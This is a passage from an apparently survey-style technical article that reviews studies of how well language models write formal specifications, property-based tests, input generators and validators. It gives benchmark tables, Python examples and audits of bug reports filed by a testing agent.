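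Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, produced a version that passed verification for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts, but only about half passed on the first attempt. Most of the difficulty was in the proofs, so a failed first attempt doesn't necessarily mean that the specification was wrong. In the team's statistical model, each additional proof helper that a program needed cut the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 5% for each additional line of other annotations. In only 7 of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 did the code pass verification but the tests expose a weak or missing postcondition.

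Passing verification does not guarantee that a specification is right, so the team compared all the preconditions and postconditions with versions written by experts. They judged 106 of 110 (96.4%) to be logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strict. In one of the weak cases, the model omitted the requirement that the array not be empty, but the program handled empty arrays safely anyway. Dafny accepted all four errors because they were consistent with the code. The team then added tests that ought to fail, such as a call with an invalid input, and reported an error whenever Dafny accepted one. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four specifications.

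This is by far the highest accuracy in any of these studies, but the models had a lot of help. They saw a correct program, and both the program and the tests constrained what they could write. A fair comparison would give a model the same tests and number of attempts when it writes the programs, which would raise its program score as well. The study is better evidence that the method is practical, at least if someone has already written good code and tests.

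### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have generally written better properties. Comparing OpenAI models within each study, so that the tasks and the scoring are the same, gives:

| Study and measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues, no false alarms, whole task | GPT-3.5: 46% | GPT-4: 63% |
| Richter and Wehrheim, no false alarms, both conditions | GPT-4o: 73% | GPT-5 Chat: 81% |
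| Richter and Wehrheim, no false alarms and every wrong program caught | GPT-4o: 31% | GPT-5 Chat: 40% |
| Faria and colleagues, verified on the first attempt | GPT-4: 20% | GPT-5.2: 33% |
| Faria and colleagues, verified within ten attempts, with error messages | GPT-4: 35% | GPT-5.2: 89% |

Lahiri suggests that more capable models write better specifications, and the results in the table support this. The largest gain by far is in using error messages, although the figures from Faria and colleagues cover proofs as well as specifications. Progress on full properties from a single attempt looks slower and isn't entirely consistent. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4o wrote at least one answer that caught every wrong program on 92 HumanEval tasks, while GPT-5 Chat did so on 83.

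Models have also become better at writing programs over the same period, so rising scores for properties don't show that the gap between the two is closing. To test whether it is, a study would have to give older and newer models the same tasks and score both their programs and their properties.

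## Input generators and validators

An input generator can fail by producing invalid inputs, which the program isn't required to handle, or by producing only valid inputs for which a faulty program happens to give correct output, as in the `find_max` example.

Invalid inputs tend to get noticed because they cause alarms, and a programmer who investigates an alarm will see that the input broke the rules. When valid inputs miss a bug, every test passes, just as it would for a correct program, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

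### A generator that almost never repeats a number

Suppose the task is to return the first position of a number x in a sorted list, where numbers may repeat. Here are a faulty program and a generator of test inputs:

```python
from bisect import bisect_right
import random

def first_position(a, x):
    return bisect_right(a, x) - 1

def generate():
    a = sorted(random.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(10))
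    return a, random.choice(a)
```

`bisect_right` finds the place just after the last copy of x, so the program returns the last position instead of the first. The answer is wrong only if x occurs more than once. The generator's inputs are all valid, and its range is a common one in contest problems. If N is the number of possible values, here 2,000,000,001, the chance that a list of ten numbers contains any repeat is:

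P(repeat) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N)…(1 − 9/N) ≈ 45/N

Ten numbers form 45 pairs, which is where the 45 comes from. To expose the bug, x itself must have a copy in the list, and the chance of this in one test is 1 − (1 − 1/N)⁹, or about 9/N. The range therefore decides almost everything:

| Numbers drawn from | Chance that a list contains a repeat | Chance that 100 tests expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
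| −20 to 20 | 70% | almost 100% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 4.4% | 59% |
| −10⁹ to 10⁹ | 1 in 44 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

Longer lists barely help. With 100,000 numbers from the widest range, about 92% of lists contain a repeat somewhere, but a randomly chosen x has a copy only about once in 20,000 tests. It works much better to create repeats deliberately:

```python
def generate_with_repeats():
    values = [random.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(3)]
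    a = sorted(random.choices(values, k=10))
    return a, random.choice(a)
```

Now x has a copy in about 97% of tests. The change is easy, but only for someone who has thought that repeats might cause mistakes.

### Valid generators and generators that expose a bug

*Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the two abilities separately on 208 contest problems, of which 129 came from a Chinese olympiad for school students and 79 were standard exercises on well-known algorithms.

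In one task, models wrote a Python generator from the problem description. The researchers ran it ten times and gave each input to at least five programs that a contest site had accepted. The generator counted as valid if all the programs finished within ten seconds and agreed on every input. Models also had to set certain variables to their largest allowed values, so they couldn't succeed by producing only tiny inputs.

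In the other task, models also saw a faulty program, one that had passed at least 60% of the contest site's tests but not all of them. They had to write a generator whose single test made this program give a wrong answer, crash or run out of time, while a correct program ran normally. These are the results for one attempt:

| | Valid, olympiad | Valid, exercises | Exposes the bug, olympiad | Exposes the bug, exercises |
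|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 88.5% | 89.2% | 58.9% | 48.0% |
| o1-mini | 84.8% | 69.9% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 85.5% | 62.7% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4 | 88.0% | 91.1% | 37.8% | 32.1% |
| Human volunteers | 96.1% | 95.1% | 90.1% | 82.1% |

The volunteers were six undergraduates with at least three years of contest experience, and they had 15 minutes per generator. The best model was 4 to 8 points behind them at writing valid generators but 23 to 33 points behind at exposing bugs. Claude 4 was among the best models at the first task and among the worst at the second, so a high validity score is a poor predictor of whether a model's tests will expose bugs.

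Cao and colleagues kept only problems that o1-mini had solved in one attempt, which allows a rough comparison with programming. The model wrote a valid generator for only about 79% of these 208 problems. It would probably not solve all 208 again, since some of its solutions may have been lucky. Still, writing a valid generator was apparently harder than solving the problem, at least for this model. All the models tested are now old, and current ones may well do better.

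Part of the difficulty in exposing bugs is finding them in the code. For 66 faulty programs, the researchers wrote an explanation of the fault and instructions for triggering it. Models given these exposed the fault much more often on the first attempt, but they did not expose every fault even with ten attempts.

One of the faulty programs counts the eight-digit dates between two given days that read the same backwards as forwards, but it ignores leap years. Only one such date falls on 29 February, in the year 9220 (92200229), so a test exposes the bug only if its interval includes that day. A generator that picks two random dates between the years 1000 and 9999 would include it about one time in six, while one that picks only dates near the present would never find the bug.

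With ten attempts, GPT-4o's success rate on the olympiad problems rose from 52.6% to 91.6%. A tester doesn't have to choose among the ten generators, as they would with ten postconditions. They can run all ten, and only one needs to expose the bug, provided that something removes the invalid inputs.

### Large inputs that are too easy

Some faulty programs give the right answer but take too long, and a large input does not always reveal this. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a slow program walks from each node to the root separately.

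If a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, the nodes of a tree with 100,000 nodes are on average about 12 steps from the root. The slow program then needs about 1.2 million steps, which is easily fast enough. If the tree is instead a single chain of the same size, which is also a valid input, the program needs about 5 billion steps.

When language models are asked to write generators for inputs that slow programs down, the generators often produce only generic large inputs. In *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most of GPT-4o's generators did this.

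In Yang and colleagues' system, the model reads a program and states a condition inside it that would make it slow, such as a list reaching a sorting routine in reverse order. A fuzzer, a tool that tries many altered inputs, then searches for inputs that meet the condition. The resulting tests made programs execute 54% more instructions on average than tests from GPT-4o's generators. Yang and colleagues argue that models recognise such conditions fairly well but struggle to find inputs that trigger them.

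### Checking the inputs with a validator

An input validator is a precondition in executable form, and it can remove a generator's invalid inputs before they cause false alarms. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, built a system around this idea:

1. A model writes a generator, along with about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases.
2. A model also writes a validator from the problem description.
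3. The validator must accept the sample inputs in the description. If it doesn't, the model repairs it.
4. The validator checks every generated input. If it rejects one, it reports the broken rule, and the model repairs the generator.

The new validators accepted only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, an existing collection of contest problems in which many tests came from altering other tests.

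Wang and colleagues observed that models make far fewer mistakes in validators than in generators. Other evidence also suggests that validators are easy to write. In Yang and colleagues' study of slow programs, GPT-4o had up to five rounds to write a validator that accepted a problem's official tests. It succeeded on 289 problems, 280 of them in the first round. The study dropped problems without a passing validator, so 280 out of 289 overstates the first-round success rate. If Yang and colleagues tried all 300 problems they had selected, the rate was 93%.

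This test has a more serious limitation, because every official test is valid. It can catch a validator that is too strict, but not one that is too weak. For the task of finding the first position of x, the following validator would pass:

```python
def valid(a, x):
    return x in a
```

If a validator doesn't check that a list is sorted, no sorted list can reveal the omission. Even a validator that always returned `True` would pass a test that uses only valid inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't ensure correctness. Detecting that a validator is too weak requires inputs known to be invalid, which contest sites don't usually publish.

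Wang and colleagues likewise say they have no automatic way to detect an overlooked rule. The example validator in their paper, about 200 lines long, checks input that describes countries on a map as polygons, no two of which may overlap. It looks for a corner of one polygon strictly inside another and for edges that cross. If the input contains the same square twice, neither check finds anything, because each corner lies on the other square's boundary and the edges coincide or touch without crossing. The validator therefore accepts two countries that overlap completely. It also omits the rule that an input may contain at most 35 maps.

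#### Asking several correct programs

As a second safeguard, Yang and colleagues ran each input through all the programs labelled correct and discarded it if more than 5% gave a different output. This should remove many of the invalid inputs that a weak validator lets through, because programs often give different outputs when an input breaks the rules.

The safeguard can't detect an invalid input that all the programs treat alike. It could also discard some of the best tests. If more than 5% of the supposedly correct programs share an undiscovered bug, a valid input that exposes it will make them disagree with the rest, and the safeguard will discard that input. The validity scores from Cao and colleagues depend on a similar agreement test, so they have the same weaknesses. The method also needs several correct programs, which a developer testing new code doesn't have.

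### The effect on judging programs

One way to measure generators and validators together is to run their tests on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. Invalid inputs tend to lower the true positive rate, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Inputs that miss bugs lower the true negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that the tests reject.

Wang and colleagues used 1.72 million contest submissions for 10,166 problems to measure how often tests accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. For more than 4,000 of these problems, the old CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs, but only because they rejected almost everything, including at least 90% of the correct programs. The two main causes were invalid inputs and the lack of a way to judge problems with several right answers.

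The new tests almost doubled the number of problems on which both rates were high. A smaller version, with a quarter as many tests per problem as the old collection, still increased that number by more than 80%. The new collection also includes programs for judging answers to problems with several right answers, so better generators and validators account for only part of the improvement.

He, Choi and colleagues compared different kinds of inputs more directly. They had GPT-4o write ten inputs, then write programs that generate random inputs. For problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", it wrote a separate generator for each answer, since random inputs might nearly all give the same answer. Finally, it described some plausible but flawed solutions and wrote generators for inputs meant to make them fail. A validator written by GPT-4o filtered all the inputs, and human-written solutions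 supplied the outputs.

The table gives the results for programs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and by people. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall is the true positive rate.

| Tests | Qwen, precision | Qwen, recall | People, precision | People, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs written directly | 42.4% | 92.3% | 62.7% | 94.2% |
| With random generators added | 64.7% | 92.0% | 76.8% | 93.2% |
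| With generators for likely mistakes added | 79.2% | 91.7% | 79.1% | 93.0% |
| Old CodeContests tests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 77.9% | 86.3% |

Adding generators caught many more wrong programs and caused few additional false alarms. Precision also depends on how many of the programs were correct, so only figures within the same column are comparable.

The generators for likely mistakes raised precision by 14.5 points for Qwen's programs but only 2.3 points for programs written by people. He, Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to slow programs. Of the wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by the three models they tested ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

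Inputs that a model writes directly are usually small, which limits the faults they can reveal. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports a similar weakness in complete tests, where three open models wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. Many of the tests were wrong, and the rest often detected less than 60% of faults.

#### Later systems

A newer system, *AutoCode* (2025), checks its tests in several rounds. On problems held back for the evaluation, its verdicts agreed with the official ones almost 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for the tests from He, Choi and colleagues. Models can therefore produce very accurate tests with enough checking, but these figures don't measure how often a first attempt at a generator succeeds.

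*CodeContests-O* addresses missed bugs by running the model's tests on programs known to be right or wrong. If a wrong program passes, the model receives that result as feedback and tries again. The final tests accepted 89.35% of correct programs and rejected 90.30% of wrong ones. The evaluation used the whole pool of about 11 million programs, which may include some that supplied the feedback, so the tests might do less well on unfamiliar mistakes.

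A generator's average score over wrong programs can hide serious gaps. If 90 of 100 wrong programs make the same simple mistake, a generator that triggers only that mistake scores 90%. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* criticises existing benchmarks for rewarding the detection of common, trivial bugs. It proposes choosing a small set of wrong programs that represents the different kinds of error.

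### Proving that a generator is valid

VeriContest uses a stricter method. Xie and colleagues had a language model write each generator in Verus, along with a proof that every input it produces meets the problem's precondition. If G(s) is the generator's output for settings s, and P is the precondition, Verus has to confirm that P(G(s)) holds for every s. A trial run checks only the inputs that the generator happens to produce during that run.

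The guarantee depends on the precondition P being correct. If P omits a rule, a generator can break that rule and still pass. The two experts who reviewed each precondition agreed on 993 of the 1,006, and the other 13 all needed correction.

The method is also demanding because models are generally poor at writing proofs. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of given programs correct in one attempt. Proving a generator valid is presumably easier than proving a solution correct, since preconditions tend to be simpler than postconditions. Xie and colleagues don't report how many attempts the generators took.

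Proving that a generator produces only valid inputs does not ensure that the tests find bugs. The generator that drew numbers from −10⁹ to 10⁹ is valid because its lists are always sorted and within the limits. A generator that returned the same one-element list every time would also be valid. Xie and colleagues therefore also prompted the model to identify likely mistakes and write special generator modes to target them, including one that produces many duplicates and others that produce the smallest and largest allowed inputs.

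The resulting tests ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs, but this is weak evidence that they would expose most bugs. The faulty `first_position` has only one line in its body, and every test runs it. A better measure is how many wrong programs pass all the tests. The deliberately broken programs in VeriContest can't provide this figure, because Xie and colleagues discarded any that passed every test. Some of the discarded programs may have been correct, and others may have contained the kind of bug that the generators miss.

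## Experiments with planted bugs

Most of the studies described so far scored properties and generators separately. Researchers measure the two together by planting bugs in working code, having a model write complete property-based tests, and counting how many bugs the tests catch.

### Tests written from library documentation

Vikram and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023. They chose 40 functions from ten Python libraries and gave each model a function's official documentation to use as the specification. They scored the tests on three measures:

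- A test is valid if it runs 1,000 times without crashing.
- It is sound if none of its assertions fails in those runs. The researchers assumed that the library was right, so a failed assertion meant that the test was too strict.
- Property coverage is the share of documented properties whose violation the tests can detect.

To measure coverage, the researchers had GPT-4 list five properties for each function and write five faulty versions of the function per property, each of which changed the function's real output. A property counted as covered if any of a model's five attempts produced a valid and sound test that caught at least one of that property's faulty versions.

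Models did best when they first listed some properties and then wrote a short test for each:

| Model | Valid tests | Valid and sound tests | Properties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 41.7% | 20.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.4% | 31.0% | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.2% | 15.5% | 12% |

Most of GPT-4's failures were crashes. In one test, for example, the generator set no upper limit on the number of days, and Python raises an error when that number is too large. Of the tests that ran without crashing, 77% were sound.

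Some unsound tests were wrong only in rare cases. In the ISO calendar, every week belongs entirely to one year, so 1 January 2021 falls in the last week of 2020. GPT-4 wrote a test that allowed for late December dates belonging to the next year, but not for early January dates belonging to the previous one. The test wrongly reports a bug for only about one date in 430, so a short trial run could easily miss the mistake.

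The coverage figures are rough because GPT-4's list of properties contained mistakes. One property required running totals never to decrease, which is false if the numbers can be negative. The running totals of [2, -3], for instance, are 2 and -1.

These models are now old, and newer tools have improved on the method. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same tool with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. A newer agent covered more of the code than that tool did in seven of the ten.

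### How PBT-Bench works

Jing and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with PBT-Bench, which has 365 planted bugs across 100 problems. Each bug makes a library break a rule in its documentation but still pass its existing tests. The model works as an agent that can read the documentation and run and revise its own tests, usually for up to an hour per problem.

The bugs have three levels of difficulty:

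- Level 1 (87 bugs) needs at most one condition on the input, such as a certain size or range.
- Level 2 (184 bugs) needs several conditions at once.
- Level 3 (94 bugs) needs a sequence of calls, or a comparison between several runs.

A test finds a bug only if it fails with the bug present and passes without it. Recall is the share of bugs found, averaged over problems.

Each model worked with two prompts. An open-ended prompt asked for a test that fails on the current library and would pass after a fix, and left the method to the model. No model used Hypothesis, so all of these tests used fixed examples. The property-testing prompt required Hypothesis and tests of every documented guarantee. It also listed useful kinds of properties and asked for at least five tests with 200 random inputs each.

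| Model | Recall, open-ended prompt | Recall, property-testing prompt | Change in points | Problems with every bug found, property-testing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 | 56.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 | 37.0% |
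| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 | 38.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 | 25.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 | 21.0% |

The small difference between the top two models on the property-testing prompt could easily be due to chance.

### Why the prompt matters so much

Claude Opus 4.8 went from one of the worst models to one of the best when the prompt changed. With the open-ended prompt, it tended to stop after finding one bug. It found at least one bug on 97% of problems but every bug on only 12%, and it typically wrote two tests per problem, compared with eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 apparently took literally the main instruction to write "a test" that fails. The prompt also included a note that there might be several issues and that the model should try to cover as many as possible.

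To find out which part of the property-testing prompt helped, Jing and colleagues wrote a shorter version. It still required Hypothesis and told the model to cover the documentation, but it left out the kinds of properties, the minimum number of tests and the step-by-step instructions. Opus 4.8 scored 80.8% with the short version and 81.0% with the full one, so it already knew how to write property-based tests. The instruction to cover the documentation probably accounts for the improvement, though the experiment can't separate its effect from that of using Hypothesis. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 71.3% with the short version and 78.0% with the full one, so it also benefited from the detailed guidance.

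DeepSeek V3.2's lower score with the property-testing prompt may have little to do with property testing. It sometimes failed to save a test file, which counted as finding no bugs. On the 42 problems where it saved a file in every run, its recall rose from 59.3% with the open-ended prompt to 71.3% with the property-testing prompt. These problems may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that the tests it did save were no worse. Nobody has explained Grok 4.1 Fast's decline.

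Rewording a prompt can change recall by several points. The team tested Sonnet 4.6 with the original and two paraphrases of each prompt. Across the three wordings, recall ranged from 65.0% to 78.7% for the open-ended prompt and from 76.2% to 84.2% for the property-testing prompt. Both ranges are wider than the model's 6.7-point gain from property testing.

### Results by level, and a bug that models overlooked

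Harder levels lowered recall for every model with the property-testing prompt, but not dramatically for the best ones:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.1% | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.6% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.0% | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.5% | 43.7% | 29.8% |

One of the bugs that models most often missed is only at level 2. It is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that can be searched in both directions, by key or by value. Calling `update()` should add new entries to the existing ones. With the bug, if the new entries come from another bidict, they replace the old ones instead. This test would catch it:

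```python
from bidict import bidict
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.sets(st.integers(), min_size=1), st.sets(st.integers()))
def test_update_merges(old, new):
    target = bidict({k: str(k) for k in old})
    target.update(bidict({k: str(k) for k in new}))
    assert dict(target) == {k: str(k) for k in old | new}
```

The first two lines inside the function build a non-empty bidict and update it from a second one. The last line checks the property that the result has all the old and new entries. If `old` is {1} and `new` is {2}, the correct library keeps both entries, while the faulty one keeps only the entry for 2. The generator also has to avoid invalid updates, because by default a bidict rejects a value that already belongs to another key. It pairs each number with its own text form, so no two keys share a value.

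Neither the property nor the generator is difficult to write. Most random inputs trigger the bug once a test calls `update()` with a bidict, but models rarely wrote that call. Without the second `bidict` in the function, the test would give `update()` an ordinary dictionary and would never fail, however many inputs it tried.

Another bug that models often missed needs a much more specific input. It appears when a TOML configuration file splits one table into three or more sections, with other tables in between. If the library reads such a file and writes it back, the result defines the same table more than once. A standard property, that reading a file and writing it back should preserve its contents, can catch this bug, but only if the generator produces this unusual layout.

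These are the only two bugs that no combination of the eight original models and two prompts found reliably, meaning in at least two of three runs. Together, the 16 combinations reliably found the other 363, or 99.5%. The best single combination, Sonnet 4.6 with the property-testing prompt, reliably found 317. To find nearly all the bugs, a developer would have to run many models and deal with all of their false alarms. Adding Opus 4.8 to the 16 combinations yielded no new bugs.

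### Why tests missed bugs

Jing and colleagues classified 160 missed bugs from runs with the property-testing prompt. The generator was at fault in 62% of them. Half of these cases involved a range of values that did not include the bug's trigger, and the other half involved `assume()`, a Hypothesis command that discards inputs failing a condition. For example, one bug appeared only when two values were equal, but Sonnet 4.6 had written `assume(val1 != val2)`, which discarded those inputs.

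An incorrect assertion caused only 21% of the failures. The percentages are approximate because the team used automatic rules to classify the failures. Still, they suggest that models more often chose the wrong inputs than the wrong property, as in the studies of generators on contest problems.

### What the scores leave out

PBT-Bench's scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set of similar bugs, because during development the team dropped or redesigned any problem where Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 both found every bug in a single attempt with the open-ended prompt. For example, if the team had dropped as many problems as it kept, and a model could find every bug in the dropped ones, a recall of 83% on the remaining problems would correspond to about 92% on the full set.

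The team included only bugs that a property-based test can detect without files, network connections or clocks. Many real bugs don't meet this condition, so this restriction also raises the scores.

The scoring rule puts broad tests at a disadvantage. Suppose a library contains bugs A and B, and one test triggers both. If the researchers remove only one bug, the test still fails because of the other. It therefore earns no credit for either bug, although a developer would find it useful. The team made sure that each bug has some inputs that trigger it alone, but a test that draws many random inputs may still trigger several bugs.

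The most important omission for judging reliability is a measure of false alarms, which are tests that fail on correct code. Such a test earns no credit, but it doesn't lower recall either. With the property-testing prompt, Opus 4.8 wrote an average of 22 tests per problem, and its recall would be the same if half of them were too strict. The team's published records include the share of tests that found a bug, but correct tests that find nothing also lower that share, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

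Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked both kinds of error in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, though on simpler bugs. They used a tool to make 695 small changes to 82 Python functions, using only functions whose original code passed every system's test. GPT-5's tests caught 70.5% of the changes, and tests by Claude Code, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 70.8%.

The researchers also read 20 tests from each of four systems and accepted a test only if it ran and all its properties were correct. They accepted all 20 from Claude Code, 14 from GPT-5 with a tool for searching the project's code, and 13 from DeepSeek V3.2. The samples are small, but they suggest that an agent can largely avoid false alarms and still miss about three in ten simple bugs.

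The paper's own system, PROBE, caught as many as 78.0% of the planted bugs by looking for properties that are too weak. After one agent writes a test, a second agent tries to write a wrong program that passes it. If the second agent succeeds, the system uses the wrong program to strengthen the property. Without this step, scores fell by 7.5 to 11.6 points.

In one example, a function labels each item in a sequence to show whether it is the first and whether it is the last. The planted bug labels every item as the last. One test checked only that the first item had the right label and that no items were missing, so it did not catch the bug. Another test counted the "first" and "last" labels and required a total of two, which exposed the bug.

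### Property tests compared with example tests

Property-based tests are not clearly better at catching bugs than ordinary tests with fixed inputs and outputs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 16 HumanEval tasks whose official solutions contain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test. Each kind caught the mistake in 11 tasks (68.75%), and together they caught it in 13 (81.25%).

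With only 16 tasks, the true rate for either kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 86%. The two kinds gave different results on just four tasks, and each did better on two of them.

One of these tasks is to compute Fibonacci numbers, and the official solution is far too slow for large inputs. The example tests went up to 35, while the property tests drew numbers up to 100 and ran out of time, which counted as catching the bug. The generator's large inputs exposed the bug, since the property required only that the result not be negative. In another task, the solution gives wrong answers for zero and negative numbers. The example tests included some of these, but the property tests drew only positive numbers and so missed the bug.

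Before counting the bugs, the researchers removed 48 of 468 example tests (10.3%) and 7 of 146 property tests (4.8%) because the tests themselves were wrong. The lower rate for property tests partly supports the argument by He and colleagues that stating a property is easier than predicting an exact output. However, tests for the same task may share a mistake, so the evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers.

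PBT-Bench shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Among the missed bugs that Jing and colleagues classified, a wrong expected value or other incorrect assertion caused 59% of the misses by example tests and 21% of those by property tests.

PBT-Bench also provides better evidence that property tests and example tests complement each other. Tanaka and colleagues did not check whether a second batch of the same kind of test would have caught just as many additional bugs. In PBT-Bench, Sonnet 4.6's property tests reliably found 317 bugs, and its example tests reliably found another 30, for a total of 347. A bug counted only if it was found in at least two of three runs, so luck is a less likely explanation.

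Example tests and property tests also complement each other when models test generated programs. According to *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, between 3.6% and 7.4% of programs that passed a hidden set of example tests still failed a property test written by a model, though a failed test does not always mean the program is wrong.

### Comparing recall with program scores

Sonnet 4.6's recall of 83.4% is not comparable with a pass@1 for programs, because it counts bugs rather than whole tasks. Sonnet 4.6 finds every bug on 67.0% of problems, which is closer to a pass@1. But this measure still ignores false alarms, and the tests have fewer than four bugs to catch per problem on average, whereas a postcondition in VeriContest typically has to reject thousands of wrong outputs.

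PBT-Bench also doesn't measure how well the same models write programs. To measure this, researchers could remove the affected functions from each library, have the models rewrite them from the documentation, and test the results thoroughly. PBT-Bench excludes bugs that two models found easily, so a fair comparison would restore those bugs or also exclude functions that the two models could easily write.

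## Audits of alarms raised on real and generated code

When a test fails on a planted bug, the researchers already know what is wrong with the code. On ordinary code, either the program or the test may be wrong, so somebody has to investigate. Several studies have done this and counted how many alarms were real. Such audits can't measure how many bugs the tests missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Measuring that requires planted bugs, as in PBT-Bench, where Jing and colleagues measured a recall of up to 83%.

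### An agent that tests Python packages

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages. They picked 30 by hand, including NumPy and Python's own `json`, and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent worked through 933 modules, one at a time, in these steps:

1. It reads the module's code and documentation, and looks at how other code calls it.
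2. It lists properties that the module explicitly claims to have, such as that decoding an encoded value gives back the original.
3. It writes Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties and runs them.
4. It screens each failure by asking whether the failure is reproducible, whether the input is realistic, whether the module really promises the property, and whether the problem would affect users.
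5. If it decides that the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test and returns to step 3. Otherwise it writes a bug report with a short script that reproduces the problem.

The prompt also tells the agent to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones. This avoids false alarms but makes missed bugs more likely.

The agent wrote 984 reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules. To estimate how many were right, Maaz and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.1 score all of them with a rubric meant to weed out obvious false alarms. They then drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%, and two of the researchers judged each one. Of the 50, 28 (56%) described real bugs, including 16 (32%) that were worth reporting to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the true share of real bugs could plausibly be from 42% to 70%.

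The 56% applies only to the top-scoring four-fifths of the agent's reports, because the sample was drawn from those. If the rest were all false alarms, the share for the full set would be about 45%. Maaz and colleagues estimate that each real bug cost $9.93 in model use, but they applied the 56% to all 984 reports. At 45%, the cost would rise only to about $12.40.

The two judges often disagreed before they discussed the reports, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Whether an alarm is real is therefore partly a matter of opinion, at least for people who don't maintain the package.

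After this review, the team wrote a stricter 15-point rubric. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 (86%) described real bugs. A developer who read only these 21 would see few false alarms but would probably miss several hundred real bugs in the other 98% or so of the reports.

A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten important packages. According to the team's blog post, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, and review averaged one hour per bug. The team dropped a report if any of the three was unsure of it, then checked the rest again before filing any. An hour of an expert's time costs far more than the few dollars of computing behind a report, so the main cost of a false alarm from tools like this one is the time people spend on it.

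### Real bugs found by wrong properties

Audits count alarms, and a wrong property can still raise an alarm about a real bug. One report concerned a tool for Amazon's cloud services, in which the function `item_hash` computes a short code, or hash, for a piece of data. The agent's property, that two different lists must have different hashes, was wrong, but the function did have a bug that gave every list the same hash. This happened because a programmer had used a Python sorting command that returns nothing, so the function always hashed an empty value.

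The bug was real, but the property was too strict. The function sorts the items of a list before hashing them, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] should have the same hash. The agent's suggested repair keeps the sorting, so its test would still wrongly fail on those two lists. PBT-Bench gives no credit for a test that fails on the repaired code, whereas an audit of reports counts this report as a success because the bug was real.

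Another report shows how hard it can be to recognise a false alarm. The python-dateutil package has a function that computes the date of Easter, and the agent expected every result to be a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, one setting returned 19 April, which is a Friday according to Python, and another returned 5 May. Both results are right. The first is a date in the older Julian calendar, but Python computed its weekday using the modern calendar. Julian 19 April is the same day as 5 May in the modern calendar, which is a Sunday, and Orthodox Easter can fall in May.

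Maaz and colleagues must also have found this report convincing, since they chose it as one of five to send to maintainers. The maintainers replied that the function worked as intended, but agreed that its behaviour was confusing. The test printed in the report also could never have failed, because it ignored all errors, including failures of its own assertions.

Three of the other four reports led to patches that maintainers merged. One concerned a NumPy function that sometimes returned negative numbers when sampling from a distribution with only positive values. The property was correct and simple. The agent proposed replacing negative numbers with zero, which would have hidden the cause. The team instead traced the problem to a numerically unstable calculation and rewrote it.

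The agent also reported that `LookupDict`, a class in the requests package, doesn't behave like a Python dictionary, although its name and definition suggest it should. Somebody had raised the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had answered that the class was never meant to behave like one. Neither the code nor its documentation made this clear, so a careful human could have written the same wrong property.

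### Compilers, databases and system software

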